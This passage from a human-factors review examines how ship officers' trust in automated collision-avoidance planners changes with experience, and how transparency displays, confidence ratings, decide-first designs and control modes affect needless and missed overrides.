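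Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI system instead of a real one. A navigator's ability to reject a bad plan depends on knowledge that novices lack, so maritime studies need experienced officers as well as students.

They also need many decisions. In the example of 100 encounters, only ten could test relative self-reliance, because the officer had to be right and the aid wrong. Estimating this measure to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 such cases, or 960 encounters, which is 32 for each of 30 officers. Researchers would actually need more, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. They could reduce the number of encounters by including more bad proposals, but officers who noticed this would have good reason to trust the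 system less than they would at sea.

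## How trust changes with experience

A trust questionnaire records an attitude at one moment, usually the end of an experiment. An officer who uses a planner every day sees it succeed and fail many times, and may trust it more or less after each success or failure. To find out whether that trust is becoming better calibrated, researchers have to track it over time and compare it with how well the system performs.

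### Trust before the first encounter

Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as task difficulty and risk. Learned trust comes from experience with the system.

These layers of trust change at different speeds. Disposition is fairly stable, while heavy traffic may lower an officer's trust for ten minutes even though the officer has learned nothing new about the software. Learned trust builds up over many encounters, so an officer who joins a ship with an unfamiliar planner has to rely on temperament, the situation and what colleagues say.

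People often start with high expectations. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) found that students with little experience of an automated aid at first considered it trustworthy. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research in which people expected nearly perfect performance from algorithms. The AIM navigators also began with a favourable view of decision support, but many Norwegian seafarers would start with a low opinion of autonomous ships. An officer who expects perfection will eventually be disappointed, while one who expects little may take over before seeing what the system can do.

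### A formula for learned trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a formula for how trust changes with a machine's record. They represent a person's trust after each task by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and the predicted trust is its average:

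trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a weight s to a, and each failure adds a weight f to b. The starting values of a and b represent a person's trust before the first task. Both the starting values and the weights vary from person to person.

Suppose an officer starts with a and b both at 1, and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 5.

| Experience so far | a | b | Trust |
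|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 11 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Then one failure | 11 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Then ten more successes | 21 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Then another 45 successes | 66 | 6 | 0.92 |

It takes 55 successes to make up for one failure. If an officer had already seen 100 successes, the same failure would lower their trust only from 0.99 to 0.94.

Guo and Yang designed the formula to fit three earlier findings: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it settles down with repeated use. If the system succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches

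r × s / [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

With the officer's weights, trust settles at 0.95 for a system that succeeds 99% of the time and at 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Both scores are lower than each system's reliability, but this doesn't prove that the officer trusts the systems too little, because the score doesn't estimate the chance of success. Giving failures extra weight can also be sensible when one collision matters more than many uneventful encounters.

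Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. An automatic detector, which was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, helped them find the threats. The participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials, which took about an hour altogether. For most participants, the detector's failures had more weight in their trust than its successes.

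The researchers predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings, and one in every ten ratings after that. The typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers adapted the older models to use only the detector's record. One of them could originally also use people's interventions, which might reveal a lot about an officer's trust.

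Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the formula predicts, the trust of "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. If some officers are like this, a longer record of safe encounters will not raise their trust. The oscillators are a less certain type. The sorting used the size of the formula's errors, so they may just be people whose trust the formula predicted badly.

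### What counts as a success at sea

The formula assumes that people learn immediately whether the machine succeeded. In the drone task they did, but an officer who overrides a manoeuvre never sees how it would have ended. This can make distrust last, because someone who takes over every time gets no evidence that the system could have handled the encounter safely, and may count each safe outcome as proof that the override was necessary.

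Officers may also count a sound manoeuvre as a failure because it differs from their own plan, as some navigators in the AIM trials seem to have done. In those trials, 27 per cent of the navigators' plans differed in kind from AIM's first choice. If an officer who weights successes by 1 and failures by 5 counted every such difference as a failure, trust would settle at 0.35, even if every proposal were safe.

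Operators can mistake a failure for a success when nothing bad has happened yet. For most of the Royal Majesty's voyage from Bermuda, each hourly plot would have looked to its officers like more evidence that the navigation system was working, even though it had failed.

### Twenty-six seafarers watch a crossing

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) studied how trust changes within one encounter. Their 26 participants were captains, officers and pilots, half of whom had more than eight years at sea. They watched a 225-metre bulk carrier, making 10.5 knots, meet a container ship crossing from starboard at 12 knots. The researchers told them the bulk carrier was autonomous, but an experienced operator was actually steering it according to a fixed plan.

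The bulk carrier had to give way, and participants saw it do so in four ways. In the first half of the experiment, it turned at the usual time, either to starboard or to port. The turn to port broke the COLREGs. In the second half, it turned to starboard either early or at the last feasible moment. No run ended in a collision.

After each run, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for each of five stages: the start, routine sailing, the decision to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre, and the end. Average trust rose slightly during routine sailing, fell during the decision and the manoeuvre, and partly recovered by the end. The differences between stages were statistically significant (p = 0.024) but small. The averages ranged from 3.62 to 3.94, a spread of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Song and colleagues call the fall "sharp", which seems too strong.

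The choice of manoeuvre had a clearer effect (p = 0.002). Participants trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard at the usual time than when it turned to port (p < 0.001). Calibrated trust should differ in this way, because the port turn was the worse manoeuvre even though it avoided a collision.

The evidence on timing is weaker. Song and colleagues conclude that acting too early or too late reduced trust, but the only significant difference they report between manoeuvres is between starboard and port turns. Participants also saw both turns at the usual time before they saw the early and late ones, so the study cannot separate any effect of timing from the effect of having watched the ship before.

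The stage, the manoeuvre and the participants' backgrounds together explained 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 77 per cent. Much of the variation therefore came from some people trusting the ship more than others throughout, as one would expect if disposition affects trust.

Changes in trust between stages varied with participants' age, experience and the type of ship they knew. Those with less than five years at sea had high and stable trust, while those with more than eight started with lower trust, which fell slightly. The groups compared were very small, and only five people had less than five years' experience. The paper also describes a marked fall in trust among participants younger than 30, but the youngest participant was 29, so this group contained only 29-year-olds.

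Participants gave all five ratings after the run, so they rated their "initial trust" from memory, already knowing what the ship had done. The results suggest that this hindsight affected the ratings. The four versions began identically, so the manoeuvre should have influenced trust only in the later stages. Instead, it affected trust overall, with no sign that its effect differed between stages (p = 0.725). A participant who disliked the turn to port may have remembered trusting the ship less from the start. However, with so few participants, the analysis could also have missed a real difference between stages.

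The paper describes its procedure inconsistently. A table lists two groups of 20 in each half of the experiment, or 40 people, although only 26 took part. Counting runs instead of people doesn't explain the total, since 26 people who each watched two versions would produce 52 runs. The method section describes sessions in a full ship simulator, while the discussion mentions videos embedded in an online questionnaire.

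Participants also rated the ship's dependability, its predictability, its similarity to a trained human operator, their faith in it in future encounters, and how unsafe they felt. The first four ratings were correlated, and the researchers call their common factor "system competence". The safety rating formed a separate factor, "situational safety", perhaps partly because it was the only negatively worded question. Negative wording also causes this problem in scales of trust and distrust.

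### The Bayesian network

Song and colleagues then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Age, experience and type of ship feed into initial trust, and trust at each later stage depends on trust at the stage before. The network adds the direction and timing of the turn at the decision stage, and system competence and situational safety at the end. It sorts ratings into low (1–2), medium (3–5) and high (6–7).

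The estimated chance of low trust for a turn to port at the usual time is 33 per cent during the avoidance and 27 per cent at the end. High trust during the avoidance is most likely after a starboard turn at the usual time, but the chance is only 28 per cent. Medium trust is the most likely result for every manoeuvre, as expected with an average rating close to 4.

System competence had the strongest influence on high final trust. But participants rated competence and trust in the same questionnaire after the same run, so this may reflect little more than their overall opinion of the ship. The researchers calculated the network's trust probabilities from these participants' ratings and did not test its predictions on anyone else. They also assumed that each stage depends directly only on the one before, so the network can't account for an officer who remembers a failure from last month.

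The larger limitation is that participants could only watch the ship, not take control. A fall in trust of a third of a point might never lead to an override, or being able to take control might have kept trust steady.

### Early, easy and false

The order of events doesn't affect the result of Guo and Yang's formula. One failure and ten successes give a trust of 0.65 whether the failure comes first or last, so the formula can't represent a lasting bad first impression. Some AIM navigators described such an impression after an early mismatch.

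Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used a fault-diagnosis aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures changed trust more than correct recommendations did, which supports giving failures more weight. They also had a stronger effect on complacency, the tendency not to check the aid. A failure can therefore improve calibration if the officer had stopped checking.

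Trust also depends on the kind of error an aid makes. In two experiments with an aid for spotting targets, errors on easy trials undermined people's trust. A planner that misses a large ship in clear weather would probably lose more trust than one that misses a kayak at night. Officers may reason that software that fails at something so simple can't be good at anything harder. This is reasonable if the same tasks are hard for software and for people, but software may fail at a task people find easy and still be excellent at one they find hard.

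*Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on decision aids, found that false alarms reduced trust significantly more than misses did, and that people often underestimated an aid's reliability. Older and younger adults reported similar trust but relied on the aid to different degrees, apparently because they perceived their workload differently.

Misses may be more dangerous than false alarms. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants reviewed a model's results and did consistently worse when it had missed a target than when it had made other errors. They performed better when false alarms made up a larger share of the model's errors, and the mix of errors mattered most when the model was highly accurate.

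The two findings are consistent, since an officer who gets a warning about empty water can see that it is wrong, but a boat that the system has missed may leave nothing on the display to question. If designers adjusted a planner to win officers' trust, they might remove false alarms but cause more misses, which people find harder to catch. Too many false alarms are also a problem, as the override rates for clinical alerts suggest.

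### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants to see how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. In the first, 361 people used application details to forecast how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

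The model was more accurate in every study. People's average errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's in predictions about the students, and 90 to 97 per cent larger when ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it.

In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own errors lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.7 to 2.5, a drop that could be due to chance. Even participants who had seen the model outperform them were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results. This difference was significant in three of the four studies that could test it. It was not significant in the other study (p = 0.11), but it was in a direct repeat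 of that study with 1,036 people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the repeat because similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites work by Logg and colleagues in which people trusted algorithms too much, and several experiments in which people relied more on systems that were more accurate.

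These results are compatible if people start with a good opinion of an algorithm and lower it too much after seeing a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who had seen no results had more confidence in the model than in themselves. On a ship, the same pattern would lead crews to miss necessary overrides while the planner was new and make needless ones after they first saw it make a mistake.

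Navigators might react less strongly than these participants, because an officer can accept nine manoeuvres and override the tenth, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one method for all their remaining forecasts. But navigators could also react more strongly. The participants were young people in a university laboratory and online workers, none of them chosen for expertise in forecasting, and aversion is often stronger among experts, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*.

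People in these studies were more willing to bet on the model against another participant's forecasts than against their own. The comparison is across separate experiments, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern holds at sea, an officer who has already planned a turn will be harder to persuade than a supervisor ashore who has not.

### Regaining trust

In the formula, only further successes can restore trust, but an explanation may work faster. Participants in the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues who saw an aid make errors distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. If a company tells its officers that rain clutter caused the planner's error, the explanation should raise their trust only in clear weather and leave them wary in rain.

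People may also give up on an algorithm because they think it will repeat its mistakes. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers often wrongly assumed that algorithms can't learn from errors. Pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn could reduce their aversion. On a ship the assumption may be correct, because a planner with fixed weights will make the same bad proposal in the same traffic until somebody changes the software.

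After an update to the machine, an officer has good reason to give its old failures less weight. Its old successes should count for less too, because an update can introduce new faults. Guo and Yang's formula does not allow for this, since it assumes the machine's ability stays constant.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's output may also help preserve their trust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up to the forecasting studies, found that people were more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Officers might therefore keep trusting a planner after an awkward proposal if they could adjust the start of a turn.

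### Months at sea

No published study appears to have followed the same navigators' trust and overrides over months. Song and colleagues' experiment took about 30 minutes per participant, and each AIM run lasted about 25 minutes. The ferry crews Aalberg interviewed said their trust had grown gradually, but he did not measure it repeatedly. In aviation, however, a field study tracked pilots' acceptance of and trust in Auto-GCAS, a ground-avoidance system for fighter jets, through its first year.

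Short experiments provide especially little information about reliable systems. If a planner fails once in 100 encounters on average, 37 per cent of officers will see no failures in their first 100, 37 per cent will see one, and 26 per cent will see two or more. With weights of 1 for successes and 5 for failures, trust would then be 0.99 after no failures, 0.94 after one and 0.90 after two. Officers with the same temperament and the same planner would therefore differ in trust only because of luck. A shipping company could reduce these differences by sharing the whole fleet's record with every officer, though people may give less weight to failures they have only read about.

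## Showing operators the system's plan, reasons and confidence

Experience can teach an officer roughly how often a planner fails, but to judge whether the manoeuvre now on the screen is one of those failures, the officer needs information about the present encounter. A display can show what the system has detected, what it will do, the reasons for that plan and the system's level of confidence. The table shows this information for the northbound ship from the first example, which has to give way to a ship crossing from starboard.

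| Information | Example | Override error it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has detected | A circle around the westbound ship, but none around a kayak | Missed overrides, because the officer can see that the system has overlooked the kayak |
| What it will do | A track that turns to starboard and passes behind the westbound ship | Needless overrides by officers who misread the start of a sound manoeuvre |
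| Why | A note that a smaller turn would pass only 0.7 miles away | Needless overrides of sound plans that look odd |
| How sure it is | A low confidence rating in heavy rain | Both, if the rating is low mainly when the plan is bad |

Each kind of information can also cause the opposite error. Circles around all the large ships may discourage an officer from looking for small boats, and an officer may approve an unsafe plan because the reason given for it is plausible.

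The students in Madsen and colleagues' Storfjorden experiment saw only a proposed route. All seven wanted to fast-forward the encounter to see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to know which COLREGs rules the system had applied, three wanted to know which ships it had considered, and two wanted a ranked list of alternatives. On average, they rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 out of 100, but their own understanding of how it built its picture of the traffic at only 40.

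### Layers on a radar screen

Showing everything at once could overload the officer, so Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues divided the information into layers in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023). They started from a simple model in which a system gathers information, analyses it, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. The display shows the chosen manoeuvre first and then works backwards, because they expected supervisors to want to know first whether the system could avoid the collision.

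- The plan: the ship's track for the next three steps of six minutes each, its present and next course and speed, and a label such as "GW" for "give way".
- The analysis: the ship that poses the collision risk in red, any other ship that matters to the manoeuvre in orange, the type of encounter, and the directions in which the officer's own ship can turn.
- The input: a green circle around every vessel that the system has detected, its classification of each one, and the state of the sensors.

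This order is better at preventing needless overrides than at prompting necessary ones. Until the input layer appears, an unmarked vessel might be one the system has detected and judged irrelevant, or one it has not detected. An officer who reads only the plan and the analysis could easily assume that the system has detected the kayak.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested four levels of transparency on 34 navigators. The levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input. The navigators interpreted this information in 16 traffic situations of low or high complexity. The researchers classed a situation as complex if obstacles restricted the ship's own manoeuvres.

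Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Complex traffic slowed them down, increased their workload and generally reduced their situation awareness, however much the display showed. However, greater transparency prevented complex traffic from reducing their comprehension of the system's reasoning.

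The researchers advise caution in applying these results to urgent decisions. A few extra seconds of reading would matter little to an officer with 15 minutes before a collision, but could be dangerous for someone with 20 seconds to take over a canal ferry.

The experiment is good evidence that layers help navigators understand a system, but not that layers help them decide when to override it. An officer may understand that the system plans to turn to starboard for a ship ahead and still not know that the plan is unsafe. The experiment also left out bad weather and technical failures, and put the ship in direct conflict with only one other vessel at a time. These restrictions made it easier to control, but they exclude many of the cases in which a supervisor would be most needed.

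In their 2025 simulator experiments, Madsen and colleagues found that participants preferred layers that helped them foresee how an encounter would develop, much as the Storfjorden students had wanted. But adding layers did not consistently improve situation awareness. People may like a forecast of a safe passage partly because they then don't have to work out the passage themselves, which would fit the passivity the researchers noticed.

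### Why this manoeuvre and not another

When people ask why something happened, they often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose and colleagues apply this idea to a planner that gives each possible manoeuvre a cost and chooses the cheapest. Their software explains the choice in five steps:

1. It takes the planner's chosen manoeuvre.
2. It selects two alternatives. One is the original route, and the other is the cheapest manoeuvre of a particular kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed.
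3. It compares the plan with each alternative, cost by cost, and keeps only the costs on which the plan does better.
4. It picks the cost with the largest difference.
5. It translates that cost into something a navigator can use, such as the closest point of approach or the number of a COLREGs rule, and inserts it into a ready-made sentence.

Here is the calculation for a plan and one alternative, with only three costs.

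| | Collision risk | Rules | Deviation from route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Alternative | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan minus alternative | −7 | −1 | +4 | −4 |

The plan does better on collision risk and on the rules. In the notation of Jose and colleagues, where τ⋆ is the plan and τ′ the alternative, the software chooses the cost f with the lowest value of

f(S, τ⋆) − f(S, τ′)

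The lowest value is −7, so the display gives collision risk as the reason. It might show the officer that the plan would pass 1.5 miles from the other ship and the alternative only 0.7. The officer is spared reading about the rules, which made little difference, but the explanation also leaves out the deviation from the route, the one respect in which the alternative is better.

The method can therefore find a reason for any plan, good or bad, because a plan with a lower total than the alternative must have a lower value for at least one cost. Suppose the planner has overlooked a kayak and the plan's collision cost should be 12 instead of 2. The plan's true total is then 16, well above the alternative's 10, but the display still presents the plan as having less risk of collision. This matches the planner's calculation but misleads the officer about the danger. Showing the plan's main disadvantage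 as well would make the explanation more balanced, but to discover the kayak, the officer would still have to compare the system's list of detected vessels with the view from the bridge.

An explanation is of little use once the ship is already turning. The software therefore simulates the encounter in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, and then explains that decision in advance.

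Only one of the four officers in the trial accepted the plan for meeting two vessels head-on. That officer said that seeing the alternative had made the plan easier to accept, which suggests that an explanation can affect a decision but doesn't show that the decision was right. The other three had wanted to call the other vessels, but these always went straight on in the simulation, so the trial could not test whether an agreement would have worked. The only other rejection came when the ship had to give way to one crossing vessel and stand on for another.

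The officers rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but they were less sure the information was enough to accept or reject a plan. Jose and colleagues also conclude that the explanations added to the officers' workload, but they infer this from answers to a question about how quickly the officers could react, which is weaker evidence than a direct measure of workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the track on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

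All four officers had explanations in every encounter, so the trial can't show whether they would have decided differently without them. Jose and colleagues also warn that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty. They suggest giving explanations on demand, and three of the officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. This seems a good idea, because officers could then ask why the system had not chosen their own plan. The AIM navigators who dismissed advice that differed from their plans had no such explanation.

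### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

None of these trials with navigators compared both kinds of override error with and without explanations. Researchers in other fields have done this by giving people a mix of right and wrong advice and counting how often they accept each. Rejecting right advice corresponds to making a needless override, and accepting wrong advice corresponds to missing a necessary one.

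*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the aid calculated its scores for travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. With this information, the students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

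The evidence they needed was often on the screen. For instance, if the aid had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but was missing from the aid's graph. An officer looking for a vessel without a green circle would have to make a similar comparison. Displaying the evidence does not ensure that people will find it, but reducing needless overrides without increasing missed necessary ones is still an improvement.

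Some explanations make people miss more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave everyone a combined verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and this verdict was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The table compares people who saw only the combined verdict with those who saw everything.

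| Per 100 decisions | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Made the right decision | 61.8 | 66.9 |

The additional information improved accuracy by about five percentage points, but mainly because people more often followed a system that was usually right. Always following the system would have given them a higher accuracy of 75 per cent. People with the additional information also accepted wrong advice more often, but this difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Across the whole experiment, however, seeing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent, a statistically significant fall (p = 0.040). Written explanations had no clear effect on that share.

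Whether such a display would be an improvement on a ship depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the figures in the table are taken at face value, the display prevents 7.2 needless overrides for every 2 additional missed ones. It therefore does net harm if a missed override is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a needless one, as it often would be at sea. If people responded in the same way to a more reliable planner, one that erred once in 100 encounters, a missed override would have to be over 100 times as harmful before the display did net harm. A display that simply makes officers more willing to accept plans is therefore most dangerous on a ship with a poor planner.

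Seeing the separate verdicts had most of its effect when they agreed, and in those cases it reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made no difference. Yet agreement did not make the system more likely to be right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that its accuracy was 75 per cent whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same AI model, which could have made the same mistake twice. On the Royal Majesty, two wrong positions likewise agreed because they came from the same data. A bridge display that marks a plan as confirmed by two sources should therefore show whether the sources are independent.

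Reviews of this research seem to disagree. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on automation. Mishra and colleagues cite another, which found that explanations added no benefit beyond that of the advice itself. Higher accuracy would not show that transparency helps people judge when to trust a system, because accuracy tends to rise whenever people follow a mostly correct system more often. Mishra and colleagues also cite an experiment in which showing people how a model worked made them less likely to notice its large errors, perhaps because they were studying the model instead of the case.

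### Confidence ratings and the threshold for stepping in

In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) added a confidence rating to the aid in their nautical game. The rating affected neither how often people followed the advice nor how safely the ships passed, even though it seems like a more direct way to warn an officer about a bad plan.

According to the researchers' fuller 2025 account, all 56 students received the same recommendations, and half also saw a percentage that was lower in difficult encounters, where the aid made more mistakes. Students who saw the percentage followed 76 per cent of correct recommendations to turn and 61 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 75 and 51 per cent among the others. The higher rate of following wrong recommendations is undesirable, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

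The ratings were valid in that lower numbers meant more errors, but they gave people no reason to reject the advice. In the most difficult encounters, the aid was still right 7 times out of 12. Because there were only two directions to turn, a student with no other information would do best to follow the aid whatever the rating. The next table shows this comparison for three experiments.

| Task | Confidence shown | Share of advice that was right | Better choice without other information |
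|---|---|---|---|
| Nautical game | 65–69% | 58% | Follow |
| | 70–74% | 73% | Follow |
| | 75–80% | 100% | Follow |
| Uncrewed vehicles | "Somewhat" confident | 60% | Follow |
| | "Highly" confident | 90% | Follow |
| Aircraft icing | Low | 25% | Reject |
| | High | 89% | Follow |

The ratings in the nautical game also made a large difference in reliability look small. The aid was rated at 67 per cent when it was right 58 per cent of the time, and at 77 per cent when it was always right. The students may also have needed the ratings less than the researchers expected. Across both groups, they followed 81 per cent of the advice in easy encounters and 64 per cent in difficult ones. They received a score after every encounter, so they could learn for themselves where the aid tended to fail.

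A low rating could still have prompted the students to examine the traffic more closely. But the aid was least reliable when turning left and turning right would leave nearly the same distance between the ships, which is also when people find it hardest to judge. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that showing the predicted distance for each turn might help more than a percentage rating. People would then have information about the encounter itself, not just a warning to be careful.

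In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people rejected more wrong advice when the aid was only "somewhat" confident, but they also rejected more right advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so providing confidence ratings brought no overall benefit.

Confidence ratings worked better for pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

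The table shows a likely reason for the difference. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the icing aid's low-confidence advice was right only a quarter of the time. Suppose a pilot has two options and the aid has high confidence in half of all cases. A pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57 per cent of the time, but one who followed it only when its confidence was high, and otherwise took the other option, would be right 82 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives no gain in the other two experiments. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which worked well on average but meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

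At sea, a confidence rating is useful by itself only if it is sometimes above and sometimes below the level at which the officer should step in. With the 5 per cent threshold from the earlier examples, the difference between ratings of 65 and 80 per cent would be irrelevant because both would call for an override. The officer needs a rating that accurately distinguishes 90 per cent confidence from 99 per cent. Even then, a planner that has failed to detect a kayak may give a 99 per cent rating to a plan that would hit it.

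### Deciding before seeing the advice

Changing when people see advice may reduce blind acceptance more than giving them additional information. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing one ingredient. A simulated AI system selected the ingredient to remove, and was correct in 75 per cent of cases. It also suggested replacements, with reasons.

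Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and reasons immediately, in some cases with a confidence rating. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three designs were meant to make people think for themselves, and the results below combine them. Another group had no AI help.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that encourage thinking |
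|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The thinking designs helped people resist wrong advice, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions and overall accuracy hardly changed, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The designs therefore seem to have reduced the equivalent of missed overrides but added some needless ones. This would be worthwhile on a ship where missed overrides do far more harm than needless ones.

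Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so there is no good evidence that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants also found these designs more complex than one that showed the advice immediately. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose a display by asking officers which they preferred might therefore choose the less safe one.

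On a bridge, an officer could sketch a manoeuvre on the chart before the planner's track appeared. In the stand-on example, the ships get only about 0.13 miles closer in 30 seconds, so there is time for this at a range of 4 miles. A 20-second takeover would leave no time for it. Planning first may also make officers too attached to their own plans. Recipes are very different from ship handling, and nobody in this experiment had an officer's training or responsibility.

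Asking officers to plan every encounter first would also remove much of the benefit of automation. A less demanding approach is to interrupt only those who seem to trust the system too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which people could let a drone look for potholes automatically or inspect the road themselves. In bad weather, an indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable, and the screen and sound effects made the weather obvious. People who saw only this indicator kept relying on the drone, even though they could have done better themselves. Those who also received prompts at suitable moments distinguished better between damaged and undamaged road, although the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

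Zhang and colleagues similarly propose adapting the amount of information on a ship's display to the operator's state. A planner could prompt an officer to check for small boats when rain degrades the radar, because it can measure the rain. It could not time a prompt this way when it misses a boat in clear weather, because its data would not show any drop in its reliability.

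## Control modes, authority and training

A ship's control mode is the set of rules for who must act before a manoeuvre can start. In some modes the officer must act to start a manoeuvre, and in others to stop it. The mode therefore determines what the ship does if a plan appears while the officer is busy on the radio, even if the officer would have understood the plan perfectly.

### What silence means

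| Control mode | If the officer does nothing | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Action only after approval | The manoeuvre does not start | A sound manoeuvre comes late or never |
| Action unless vetoed | The manoeuvre starts after a countdown | A missed override |
| Immediate execution of an approved plan | Nothing happens before approval, but afterwards the manoeuvre starts at once and continues | A hasty approval, with no time for second thoughts |
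| Full manual control | The ship carries on as before | A danger that nobody notices |

The planner that Jose and colleagues tested needs the officer's approval, as does AIM, the decision aid in the Gothenburg trials. In the Storfjorden experiment, the plan went ahead unless the officer vetoed it, and officers who wanted to act sooner could not start it immediately.

In approval mode, a ship that has to give way will pass closer to the other ship if the officer is slow to respond. In the first example, the northbound ship would pass 1.5 miles from the westbound one if it turned 30 degrees to starboard straight away. The same turn would leave 1.3 miles if made after a two-minute countdown, but only 0.7 miles if the system waited for approval and the officer took ten minutes to respond.

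Suppose officers fail to answer 1,000 proposals, of which 1 per cent are unsafe. In approval mode, the ships miss 990 safe manoeuvres. In veto mode, they carry out all 1,000, including the 10 unsafe ones. Veto mode is therefore better unless an unsafe manoeuvre does more than 99 times as much harm as the lack of a safe one. When a ship must give way, doing nothing may itself lead to a collision, so the two harms could be similar. Approval mode makes more sense if the planner is often wrong, or if the change is optional, such as a shortcut.

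The control mode also affects what a log can show. In veto mode, an officer who agrees with a plan leaves the same record as one who never looked at it. In approval mode, an unanswered proposal can look like a rejected one. Separate accept and reject buttons would remove some of this ambiguity, but pressing one still doesn't prove that the officer checked the traffic.

### Five modes on one voyage

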